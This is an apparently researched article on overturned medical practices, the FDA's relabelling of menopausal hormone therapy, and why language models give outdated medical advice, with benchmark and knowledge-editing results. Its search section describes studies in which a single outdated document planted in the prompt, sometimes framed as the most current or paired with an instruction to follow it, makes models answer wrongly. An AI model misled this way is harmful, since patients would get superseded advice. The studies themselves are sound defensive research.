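The FDA argues that a single warning for everyone overstated the danger to the women most likely to want treatment, because the trial participants were 63 on average, while troublesome hot flashes usually begin between 45 and 55. It also thinks that too few women are getting help. It cites a survey in which about 34% of women aged 45 to 65 had moderate to severe symptoms, which would be roughly 14 million Americans, compared with the 2 million who have a prescription. Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, told Perrone that he could spend half an hour explaining the treatment to a patient, and she would still get scared when she picked up the drug and saw the warning.

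Makary and colleagues add that the treatments have changed. They attribute the extra breast cancers to the particular progestin used in the trial, which they say is no longer in common use. The trial of estrogen alone fits this explanation, since after longer follow-up there were 168 breast cancers among women on estrogen and 216 among those on placebo. This doesn't show that newer combinations are safe. The Medical Letter, an independent drug bulletin, expects the new labels to increase use among younger women and would welcome long-term safety data on the products they commonly take.

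The agency's case for removing the boxed warning is strongest for low-dose vaginal estrogen. The old warning described risks that researchers had seen only with pills. AJMC's *FDA to Remove Black Box Warnings From HRT, Debate Ensues* (2025) reports that the College had long wanted it removed from these products. However, none of the trials in two recent reviews of vaginal treatments followed women for more than a year.

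### The critics' case

Much of the criticism concerns procedure. The FDA didn't use its standing committees of outside advisers, which examine evidence in public. Perrone reports that Makary instead invited a dozen doctors and researchers who overwhelmingly favoured hormone therapy, many of whom advised drug companies or prescribed the drugs in private practice. Asked why there had been no formal committee, Makary called such meetings "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive". Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Removes Most of the Boxed Warning for Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (2026), an article in a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, criticises the agency for never publishing its criteria for choosing the panel and says some members did not adequately disclose conflicts of interest. The panel may still have reached the right answer, but its agreement is weak evidence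 of that because the panel was so one-sided.

Public Citizen also objects that the FDA acted on opinion without more safety data. The group cites a 2019 meta-analysis that linked every type of hormone therapy except vaginal estrogen to breast cancer, with the risk growing the longer women took it. That evidence is observational, and it conflicts with the trial of estrogen alone. Public Citizen's newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills, accepts in its coverage of the Rossouw analysis that the results support the argument about timing. Correcting a warning that ignored age doesn't necessarily require a new trial. But the agency removed the cardiovascular warning from the box for women of all ages, even though the analysis it relied on found a large increase in risk after 70. A box that gave the risks by age would have fitted the data better.

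The critics make their strongest claims about long-term benefits. Makary and colleagues associate hormone therapy with 25% to 50% fewer fatal cardiovascular events, 50% to 60% fewer fractures and a 35% lower risk of Alzheimer's disease. They cite papers from 1991, 1980 and 1996, all older than the trials that were supposed to settle such questions. The combined-pill trial found only 24% fewer fractures. The Women's Health Initiative set out to test essentially the same claim about the heart and failed to confirm it.

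When it announced the first new labels, the FDA also said that randomised studies show fewer deaths among women who start within ten years of menopause. The estrogen-alone trial gives this some support, since its results for deaths were more favourable in younger women. Across all ages, however, neither treatment changed the death rate.

Two of the scientists behind the Women's Health Initiative welcomed the new label but not the larger claims made for hormone therapy. JoAnn Manson of Harvard told Perrone that the old boxed warning "scares everyone away", but said the evidence for overall health benefits was less conclusive than Makary had suggested. In Scientific American's *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy*, Nanette Santoro called the change a good thing overall, but said of hormone therapy, "I do not believe that it is the elixir of youth."

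The advice on hormone therapy was therefore only partly reversed, unlike the advice on encainide and flecainide. The trials overturned the use of hormones to prevent chronic disease. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on preventive care, reviewed the trials again in 2022 and still recommended against that use. Treating hot flashes was always a separate question, and the trials' implications for it depend heavily on the patient's age.

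### Later in 2026

In September 2026 researchers reported on 20 years of data from American women with hot flashes or night sweats. Those who started hormones around menopause had 22% fewer cardiovascular events than those who took none, according to VCU Health. All the women had symptoms, which removes one difference between users and non-users, but they still chose their own treatment, as women did in the studies that misled doctors in the 1990s. In HealthDay's *Hormone therapy for menopause might have heart health benefits* (2026), the researchers warn that women should not start hormones solely to protect the heart until there is more research.

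In October the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists updated its guidance on menopausal symptoms for the first time in 12 years. In ABC News' *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (2026), Manson says the new guidance is similar to other societies' advice and recommends hormone therapy as the first choice for moderate to severe symptoms in women for whom it is suitable.

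On 30 October the FDA approved new labels for three estrogen patches, bringing the total to nine products. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports that demand for patches had risen since February and that manufacturers had doubled production in a year, although some patients still could not find them. Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, warned that broad label changes could make potential harms less visible to women who have had hormone-sensitive cancers. The agency again convened no advisory committee. At the press briefing, officials said they could provide the evidence for the changes later.

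## How often is accepted medical practice overturned, and can it be foreseen?

Between an eighth and two fifths of trials that test a medical practice already in use find it no better than the alternative, depending on which journals are counted and who counts them. The share of all medical practices that are no better than their alternatives is probably lower, because researchers mostly test practices that somebody doubts, but nobody has measured it. Some reversals are foreseeable. Conclusions based on observational studies, surrogate endpoints or one small trial are overturned more often than those based on several large randomised trials, which seldom are, though it is hard to predict which of the weaker ones will be.

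### Counting the reversals

Herrera-Perez and colleagues made the largest count of overturned practices. They searched the original articles in three leading journals, JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017, and found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices. Two reviewers independently judged whether doctors already used each practice and whether the trial had gone against it. Of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, 415 had gone against the practice. The team then looked for a systematic review on each of the 415 and dropped 19 cases in which the review contradicted the trial. The remaining 396 are 13% of all the trials and 24% of those that tested an established practice.

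The list includes surgery and devices as well as drugs. By one estimate, surgeons trim torn knee cartilage in more than 465,000 Americans a year. In a trial of patients who also had arthritis in the knee, physical function after six months was about the same whether they started with surgery or physiotherapy. In another trial, people on a weight-loss programme who wore an activity tracker lost 3.5 kg over two years, while those who recorded their activity on a website lost 5.9 kg.

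*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) covered the New England Journal of Medicine from 2001 to 2010. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 reversed it, 138 reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covered leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and found a much lower rate of reversal.

| Count | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
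|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, one general journal | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three general journals | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, cancer journals | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Some of these reversals are debatable. Herrera-Perez and colleagues generally counted a trial as negative if it missed its main goal, but a trial can miss its goal because it was too small. One reversal they list concerns yearly mammograms for women in their forties. In a trial of about 161,000 women, those invited to screening had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, with a confidence interval from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. This result is more consistent with a modest benefit than with none, although it doesn't show whether the benefit is worth the false alarms and unnecessary treatment.

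Systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals. Another 109 had inconclusive reviews and 78 had no review. Counting only the confirmed cases would cut the share from 24% to 13%, and in the cancer journals from 13% to 4%. The reduced figures are probably too low, since a practice that nobody has reviewed may still be useless.

### From tested practices to all practices

The 40% figure covers only practices that were tested, so it does not mean that 40% of medicine is wrong. One of the journal's reviewers told Herrera-Perez and colleagues that there is no point in running a trial of something already proven. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices and test only the 100 they doubt. If 40 of those fail, the reported rate will be 40%, but only 4% of all the practices will have been overturned.

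The other 900 haven't passed a test, though, and some would fail one. Who pays for trials affects which practices get tested. Industry alone funded 9% of the 396 reversal trials, although it funded between 35% and 49% of all trials registered from 2006 to 2014. A company has little reason to pay for a trial that could end sales of a product doctors already buy. Journals may also skew the count, though the direction isn't clear. Editors may like a surprising reversal, but the reviewers thought publication bias kept many reversals from being published.

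So neither 40% nor 4% is a sound starting probability for a randomly chosen practice. The rates among tested practices are more useful when someone has doubted a practice enough to begin a large trial. The existence of such a trial is a reason for a model to be less confident in the practice, even before any results come out.

### How long guidelines and reviews last

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) used a better denominator, all the strongest recommendations in 11 American heart guidelines, whether or not anyone doubted them. They looked for each one in the next edition. Of 619 recommendations, 80% were still there, 9% had been weakened or reversed, and 11% had disappeared. If every revision removed a fifth, only about half would survive three revisions, although a recommendation that has survived one may well be more likely than average to survive the next.

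These figures measure how long a consensus lasts, not whether it is right, since a committee may replace sound advice with something better or keep a useless recommendation that nobody has tested. Guidelines also differed widely, with one keeping 15% of its strong recommendations and another keeping 94%.

Systematic reviews go out of date fairly quickly. Of 100 published between 1995 and 2005, half had new evidence important enough to justify an update within five and a half years, and seven were already out of date when published. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate of just under three years for fields where researchers publish a lot.

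A review can be outdated without being wrong. The new evidence might reveal a side effect, a better alternative, or a benefit half as large as the review had estimated. Cochrane is an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews and tries to keep them current. *The epidemiology of systematic review updates*, by Bastian, Doust and colleagues, examined 177 Cochrane reviews that had an update in 2003. The update led to a major change in the conclusions of 2.8% of them, or about five reviews. But a typical update added only two studies to the previous eight, so most of these conclusions were tested against little new evidence. By the end of 2018, half the reviews in this group had gone at least seven years without another update.

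### Which findings hold up

The best-known study of this question is *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005). Ioannidis took the 45 clinical studies from 1990 to 2003 that claimed a treatment worked and had more than 1,000 citations each, and looked for later research that was similar in size, larger, or better controlled. The later research contradicted 7 of the claims, found a much smaller or more limited benefit for another 7, and confirmed 20. Nobody had seriously retested the remaining 11.

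Six of the 45 studies had not randomised their patients, and five of those six turned out to be wrong or exaggerated, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. The exception was a report on 22 patients with a type of leukaemia, and a later randomised trial confirmed that the treatment worked. Presumably the effect was large enough to see without a comparison group.

The randomised trials whose results were later contradicted or weakened tended to be smaller, with a median of 624 patients compared with 2,165 for the rest. One trial of 200 patients suggested that an antibody could almost halve deaths from a severe bacterial infection of the blood. A later trial more than ten times as large found 11% more deaths with the antibody, a difference that could have been due to chance.

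Only two of the studies relied on typical surrogate endpoints, and later trials contradicted what both implied for patients. In one, nine people with failing lungs had more oxygen in their blood after breathing nitric oxide, but trials with 535 patients found no clinical benefit. The other measured the effect of menopausal hormones on cholesterol and a clotting protein. Two cases are weak evidence, but the heart-rhythm drugs in CAST failed in the same way.

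Someone looking for these patterns would still have missed some errors. In 1993, two observational studies with about 127,000 participants linked vitamin E supplements to roughly 40% less heart disease. Three years later, a randomised trial of 2,002 patients found 47% fewer heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths, and laboratory work on antioxidants suggested how the vitamin might work. Someone weighing the evidence in 1998 could reasonably have thought that vitamin E probably worked. In 2000, the HOPE trial, with 9,541 patients, found no benefit.

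Ioannidis also warns against assuming that the later study is the correct one. That study may have enrolled different patients or given them other treatments as well. In an interview with Ipaktchian (2012), he said many practices failed because doctors had adopted them long ago on little or no evidence.

Neuman and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in the heart guidelines. Committees kept 90.5% of the strong recommendations backed by several randomised trials, 81% of those backed by one trial or observational data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion. Some of the recommendations lost from the first group were just omitted, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that committees weakened or reversed only 3.8% of that group.

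Nearly three quarters of the recommendations based on opinion lasted until the next edition, so weak evidence does not mean that a recommendation will probably be overturned. A model that rejected every recommendation with weak evidence would also have little left to offer. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, a review of 76 heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024, found that only 14% of recommendations rested on the top level of evidence and 46% on expert opinion.

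### Do GRADE ratings predict change?

GRADE combines these warning signs into one rating, so results with low ratings should be more likely to change. *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) tested this on 150 Cochrane reviews that were updated with new data between 2016 and 2021. A result counted as unchanged if the update changed neither the direction of the effect nor whether it was statistically significant.

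| Original certainty | Reviews | Unchanged after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-certainty results were clearly more stable. Below that level, a higher rating did not consistently mean a more stable result, and very-low-certainty results held about as often as moderate-certainty ones. This may be partly because inconclusive results tend to stay inconclusive. If three small trials leave it unclear whether a drug works, a fourth small trial probably won't settle it, and the review will count as stable even though researchers have learned little.

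The number of serious flaws was a better guide than the label to whether a result would stay the same. Results with no serious flaws stayed the same 93% of the time, compared with 75% for those with one, 68% for those with two and 62% for those with three.

An earlier test was less favourable to the ratings. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015), Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans had researchers grade 160 bodies of evidence with a version of GRADE, then checked whether the estimates held as new studies appeared. Experts had expected at least 86% of the top-rated estimates and at most 33% of the lowest-rated to remain stable. By the strictest definition of stability, 71% of the top-rated and 54% of the lowest-rated did.

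Gartlehner and colleagues also measured how well the grades separated lasting estimates from the others. If you were shown one estimate that held and one that changed, and guessed that the one with the higher grade held, you would be right about 57% of the time, counting ties as coin tosses. Pure guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only 17 of the 160 bodies of evidence had the top grade, so the 71% figure is rough. The researchers who assigned the grades agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how much any such grade could predict.

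A model could therefore rely heavily on a high-certainty rating, but it should be much more careful about treating a low rating as a forecast that the answer will soon change. Such a change depends partly on whether anyone has the funding and interest to run a new study.

### A reversal from avoidance to early feeding

Most of the reversals above took away a treatment, but the one on peanuts lifted a restriction. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to withhold peanuts until age three. There was little evidence that this prevented the allergy from developing, though it seemed sensible because a child who never eats peanuts can't have an allergic reaction to eating them. The academy withdrew the advice in 2008.

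That same year, researchers reported that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Jewish children in Israel, where many babies eat peanut snacks. The LEAP trial, which Du Toit and colleagues published in 2015, randomly assigned 640 infants with severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until they were five. Among the 530 infants who had shown no reaction to peanut on a skin test at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided peanut were allergic to it at five, compared with 1.9% of those who ate it. American guidelines have recommended early peanut feeding since 2017.

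Anyone who had looked up the studies in 2000 could have seen that the advice had weak support. Foreseeing that the opposite advice was right would have been much harder. The observational comparison suggested the right answer this time, but the two groups of children differed in many ways besides peanuts. Avoidance also looked cautious but was the more dangerous choice for many of these children. A model that recommended avoidance whenever the evidence was weak would have made the same mistake.

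### Refuted claims in later papers

Researchers can keep supporting a claim for years after a large trial has refuted it. Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, read papers that cited the two 1993 studies on vitamin E and judged whether each paper as a whole favoured vitamin E for preventing heart disease, opposed it or took no side. The share in favour was 77% in 1997, 57% in 2001 (the year after the HOPE trial came out) and still 50% in 2005.

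Many researchers also kept supporting two other claims after trials contradicted them. In 1981 an influential review proposed that beta-carotene, a nutrient found in carrots, prevents cancer. Trials in the mid-1990s found no benefit, and two of them found 18% and 28% more lung cancer among people who took it. In 2006, 62.5% of the papers that cited the review still favoured beta-carotene. Similarly, a 1996 study linked estrogen to less Alzheimer's disease. Two years after the Women's Health Initiative found no such protection, 61.7% of the papers that cited the study still favoured estrogen.

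Papers that cite the original claim are more likely to defend it than papers on the subject in general, so these figures overstate support for the claims. Tatsioni and colleagues therefore also sampled papers from 2005 that cited the HOPE trial. Even among these, only 41% were unfavourable to vitamin E.

Some defenders suggested, for example, that the vitamin E trials had enrolled the wrong patients or used the wrong form of the vitamin. But the papers that favoured beta-carotene did not discuss the contrary evidence. All of the papers citing the beta-carotene review, and 96% of those citing the estrogen study, appeared in specialist journals, whose contributors may not follow large clinical trials closely.

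Many researchers stopped mentioning the old studies. By 2006 the two vitamin E papers received a fifth as many citations a year as at their peak, a much steeper fall than for other articles of the same age in the same journal. This is a sort of correction, but it leaves little trace in the text that later trains language models, because the enthusiastic papers of the 1990s are still there and researchers don't publish papers to say they have stopped citing them.

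Formal warnings may not help much either, at least when the problem is untrustworthy data. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes a study of 172 papers on clinical trials by a single nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of them and published expressions of concern about 38, but the notices did not change how often other researchers cited the papers. The study covered only one researcher's work, so its finding may not apply more generally.

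### Do the rates carry over to other fields?

Psychology has the best-known comparable figures. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, reported its attempt to repeat 100 experiments from three psychology journals. Of the original experiments, 97% had statistically significant results. Only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were on average about half as large.

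These figures aren't directly comparable with the 40% from the New England Journal of Medicine. The psychologists drew their experiments from ordinary issues of the journals, which avoids much of the bias towards doubtful claims. But a recent experiment is a single finding, while a medical practice has usually been in use for years and is often recommended by a guideline. The highly cited studies that Ioannidis followed are a closer match. Of the 34 that later research had retested, 20 (59%) held up. They should have done better than the average psychology experiment, since most were randomised trials, often with more than a thousand patients.

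Rates also differ within a field. When the group repeated psychology experiments, about half of those in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did. Cancer journals had a lower rate of reversals than general medical journals. A model that applied one rate to all of science, or even to all of medicine, would be badly calibrated in most of it.

The warning signs of reversal probably apply to other fields better than medicine's reversal rates do. In psychology too, the strength of the original evidence predicted whether a finding replicated better than the researchers' experience did. Much of economics and education rests on observational data and small studies, which were the weaker kinds of evidence in medicine. Large trials are rarer in those fields, so a claim may last for decades mainly because nobody has been able to test it properly.

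## Why do language models repeat outdated medical advice?

Language models repeat outdated medical advice mainly because they learn by predicting text, and people have had longer to repeat old claims than new ones. This training doesn't mark which claims have been superseded. Newer models are right about most reversals that were settled long ago but do worse on recent ones. A search tool helps when it finds current guidance, but one outdated document can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

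### How old claims get into a model

After a language model predicts the next word of a text, training adjusts its settings based on the actual word and the probability the model had given it. The adjustment doesn't depend on whether the advice in the text still holds, so a later article that refutes the advice doesn't cancel the earlier articles that gave it.

A model can learn that a claim is outdated if enough of its training text discusses the claim and its refutation together. Much of the medical literature doesn't discuss them together, because many researchers keep supporting refuted claims and others stop mentioning them.

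Most companies don't publish their training text, so it is hard to measure how much of it is old. OLMo 2, however, was trained on Dolma, a public collection of about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched Dolma for the titles of thousands of Cochrane reviews published since 2000. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. The paper also cites earlier research that linked frequent repetition in training text to stronger memorisation.

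The count doesn't show that old reviews caused any particular wrong answer. A text can mention a review without endorsing it, and some mentions of a title may refer to a newer version, because Cochrane often keeps a review's title when it updates the review.

### Even retractions leave little trace

Models often fail to recall that a paper has been retracted, even though a retraction notice is about as explicit a warning as a journal can give. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on 161 retracted papers from various fields. The papers had all received a lot of online attention, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training text ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

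The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Given the full text of unretracted articles, they claimed a retraction in 55 of about 49,000 answers. All three also recognised the same 14 retracted papers, when chance would have produced about one such match at most. The models had evidently retained some information about certain retractions, although the reasons they gave for them were usually wrong.

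The wording of the test may have made the models look worse than they are. The prompt included each paper's title and abstract, and models often replied that this text contained no sign of a retraction. They may have been checking the text instead of drawing on what they had learned.

The models couldn't make up for this by identifying bad papers themselves. When Thelwall asked them whether published articles had clear errors in their methods, more than half of each model's yes-or-no answers were "yes" for every journal.

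### 512 questions whose answers changed

Vladika and colleagues also tested what models had learned from the medical literature. They used GPT-4o mini to turn the abstracts of Cochrane reviews into MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions, each with the answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". A typical question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. Two people checked a sample of 100 and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the answers correct.

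Most of the reviews had never been updated. The rest covered 1,535 research questions, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. These 512 form a second set, MedChangeQA, and the two checkers went through its answers by hand.

Few of these changes are reversals in the sense used here. In 237 cases, an inconclusive review became conclusive, and in 160 the opposite happened. In the remaining 115, the verdict switched between "supported" and "refuted", sometimes in favour of the treatment.

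The three labels also miss changes in the strength of the evidence. A 2014 review concluded that probiotics prevent a severe bowel disease in premature babies and that the evidence strongly supported a change in practice. The 2023 update rated the evidence as low to moderate certainty and called for more large trials. Mistral 24B answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review, and the test counted this as outdated. But "probably, though the evidence is weaker than it seemed" might be a better answer than any of the three labels.

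Mistral's answer at least gave the date of its source. GPT-4o mentioned Cochrane in only 2 of its 16,501 answers and tended to write that "studies have shown" something, so the reader can't tell how old the studies are.

Vladika and colleagues tested eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025. On the 512 questions whose verdicts had changed, the models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers. A model guessing at random among the three possible answers would give the outdated one about 33% of the time, and on 512 questions chance could easily move that figure anywhere between 29% and 37%. Only GPT-4o, Mistral 24B and DeepSeek V3 were clearly above this range. The other five models' rates could be the result of guessing, so they don't show that those models had learned the old verdicts and kept them.

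Even those three may have been answering cautiously rather than repeating old knowledge. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match 46% of the outdated verdicts, more than any model tested, without knowing any medicine.

The models also did badly on the newest verdicts. Their F1 scores, which combine how often a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds, ran from 26 to 35 out of 100, while random guessing would score about 33. Six of the eight models scored higher against the outdated verdicts than against the newest ones, but by less than five points, and Llama 3.3 scored more than seven points higher against the newest. The results are at least as good evidence of poor medical knowledge as of a bias toward outdated knowledge.

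The full set of questions provides better evidence of a bias toward older knowledge. Average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year. The models' training text ran into 2023, so a knowledge cutoff can't explain a drop that began six years earlier. The decline fits the falling number of mentions in Dolma, although questions based on newer reviews may also be harder.

### Questions from successive guidelines

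Guan and colleagues designed a test that better separates outdated knowledge from ignorance. Their TempoMed-Bench, released in May 2026, uses successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. One language model picked out where the versions differed, and another checked the differences. Each of the 721 questions offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible alternatives that match neither guideline, and "I don't know".

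| Model | Current | Outdated | Either alternative | "I don't know" or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 45.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 picked the outdated option about ten times as often as each of the alternatives. If it had guessed whenever it didn't know the current advice, it would have picked the outdated option and each alternative about equally often. The difference is much stronger evidence of outdated knowledge than the results on Cochrane reviews, although advice that experts once endorsed may also look more convincing than an alternative written for a test.

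GPT-4o gave far fewer current answers than GPT-5, but it also gave outdated advice half as often. It chose "I don't know" for 37% of the questions. When it picked a recommendation, the recommendation was current 83% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5. This difference may be because GPT-4o declined the harder questions. Even so, a patient is usually better off with "I don't know" than with confident advice from an old guideline.

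Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the knowledge cutoff, so the cutoff is a poor guide to what a model knows. A model may have barely learned a guideline published a year before its cutoff.

Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to ask what the older guideline had recommended. The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on the current guidelines. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models simply learn whatever appears most often, because the older guideline has had longer to spread. Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget older guidelines during training. Another possibility is that models learn the advice without learning when it applied.

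A further experiment supports the second explanation. Models judged, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether a statement from the older guideline and one from the newer agreed with the guidance then in force. A model that had learned the history would switch from the old statement to the new one when the guideline changed. GPT-5 switched at the right time in under 4% of cases. In 78%, its answers followed no coherent pattern, often changing back and forth between neighbouring years.

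A model needs information about the old advice as well as the new. A doctor reading a patient's records from 2012 can't judge a treatment fairly without knowing what guidelines recommended then. A woman who took hormones in the 1990s to protect her heart may want to know whether her doctor made a mistake, and a good answer would explain that many doctors prescribed them for this purpose until large trials found no protection. Information about the old advice also helps a model identify that advice in search results.

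### Recent reversals are harder

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested 12 older and newer models in June 2026 on reversals of medical advice. On 33 reversals that had been settled for years, the models scored between 88% and 100%. On recent reversals, scores ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to 90% for DeepSeek V3, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 87% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 89%. The recent questions may have been harder for other reasons, but every model scored lower on them.

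In a separate test, GPT-5.5, from April 2026, answered 92% to 100% of questions correctly without any documents. Stronger models have come out since, so current error rates may be lower. A famous old case such as CAST is probably a poor test of a new model, because the refutation has had decades to spread.

The answer key for a recent reversal can be less certain than it looks. Ahmed and colleagues mention routine beta-blockers for heart attack patients whose hearts pump normally as a recommendation that guidelines have withdrawn or narrowed, but the 2025 American guideline still recommends starting them. A model that gave the older answer might be following a guideline still in force.

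### Does search solve the problem?

Search has so far helped less than one might hope, even though it lets a model look up the current guideline instead of relying on its training data.

Vladika and colleagues tried a very simple version. For each of the 512 changed questions, they searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and gave five models the summary of the top result. Scores rose by 3 to 16 points, but the best was only 42 out of 100. The top result may not be the newest review, or even a review at all.

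Guan and colleagues tried two systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni, that let a model plan and run its own searches. The table gives the share of correct answers. (The scores without search are higher here than in their main test.)

| Model | Search system | Current guideline | Older guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
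| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

Search helped most with recalling what older guidelines had said, raising scores by up to 14 points. On current guidelines, it added at most 5.6 points and lowered the score in two of the four comparisons. In one failure, the model found the right guideline, but a web search also returned other documents that may have conflicted with it, and the model answered wrongly.

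Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly on its own and added one outdated recommendation, with its year, to the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B then got 30% of these questions wrong, and Qwen2.5-7B 37%. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the recommendation if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, the error rates rose to 66% and 75%.

Larger models did no better in a harsher version, in which the prompt also described the old document as the most current one. The largest Llama model tested answered 58 of 64 medical questions wrong. Alongside the harsher version, Ahmed and colleagues report that a single outdated document caused GPT-5.5 to get 74 medical questions wrong out of 83 it had answered correctly. A model that follows such a prompt is doing what its user asked, so the figures of 30% and 37% are probably a better guide to ordinary searches,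 although they come from only two small models.

When the prompt included a current document and the same instruction to follow it, six models corrected between 97% and 100% of the answers they had got wrong. The benefit of search therefore depends heavily on which document it finds. The model also has to apply the document fully. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol fully applied only 77.9% of revisions, even with the new guideline in the prompt.

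Putting a date on each document doesn't help much by itself. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old recommendation twice, once with a date when it was still valid and once with a later date. Two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, switched correctly from the old answer to the new one in only 6 and 7 of 50 cases, respectively. When the prompt included the date the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama in at least 47.

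Search systems could therefore record when one guideline replaces another and pass that on to the model. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for the American Society of Clinical Oncology's cancer guidelines, which can change at any time. The system tells users when a guideline has been updated, and it outperformed the society's own guideline assistant in its developers' tests. A simpler approach is to rank newer documents higher. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, this reduced the harm from old documents by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were correct, but wrong dates could push old documents to the top.

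These methods work best when an organisation formally replaces its advice. They help less when a large trial contradicts a guideline that hasn't been revised yet. The man in the opening example could search for advice on his beta-blocker and find a guideline that is still officially current and a newer analysis that casts doubt on it, neither of which has an expiry date.

### Can developers correct the model itself?

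Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to change what a model has learned. In knowledge editing, they alter a small part of the model, or attach a memory to it, so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. They can also continue training the model on new material.

*Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo et al., 2025) tested six such methods on medical exam questions that three small models had got wrong. Most methods corrected fewer than half of the answers, whereas earlier studies had reported success rates above 90% on general facts. The edits also damaged other knowledge. After edits with a method called ROME, Llama-3.1-8B got more than a third of a set of unrelated questions wrong, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Teaching the model an explanation along with the answer improved results by up to 11.3%.

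A model may also learn a new fact without using it where it matters. Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*, tested 12 ways of updating five small models with 283 findings from cancer research published since the start of 2025. Each finding said whether one treatment was better than another, worse or no different. The researchers then tested the finding in several ways. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for continued training and for MEMOIR, the most successful editing method:

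| What the model had to do | Continued training | MEMOIR |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the original question | +49 | +60 |
| Answer a reworded version | +36 | +51 |
| Compare the treatments in reverse order | +19 | +14 |
| Compare them in an open-ended answer | About 0 | −1 |
| Recommend a treatment | About 0 | −2 |

After such an update, a model might correctly say that treatment A is worse than treatment B and still recommend A. Patients usually ask what they should do, so the last row matters most to them. Scores on the open-ended tasks rose substantially when the prompt included the right evidence, so the tasks weren't impossible. But ordinary keyword search placed the relevant study among its top three results only about 40% of the time.

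The updates didn't last well either. As the researchers added new findings week by week, MEMOIR lost 32 of the 48 points it had gained on earlier findings. Continued training lost between 20 and 30 points.

The format of the training material also matters. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, by researchers at a Chinese healthcare technology company, compared ways of teaching cancer guidelines to a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy in judging how far a cancer had spread rose from 57.6% to 64.8% when they trained it on groups of similar cases that shared one list of possible answers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 65% and 67% without this training. Retrieval and model editing mostly produced smaller gains, and both made the small model worse at realistic conversations with doctors.

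These editing experiments all used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Companies can also release a new model or rely on search, so chatbots don't have to stay out of date even if editing fails.

It can also be hard to tell whether an update has worked, because tests go out of date. The company researchers also used an older set of lung cancer questions whose official answers no longer matched the guidelines. After the most successful training, the small model's score on those questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, while its score on lung cancer questions with current answers rose from 44.8% to 58.4%.

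## Can language models tell strong evidence from weak?

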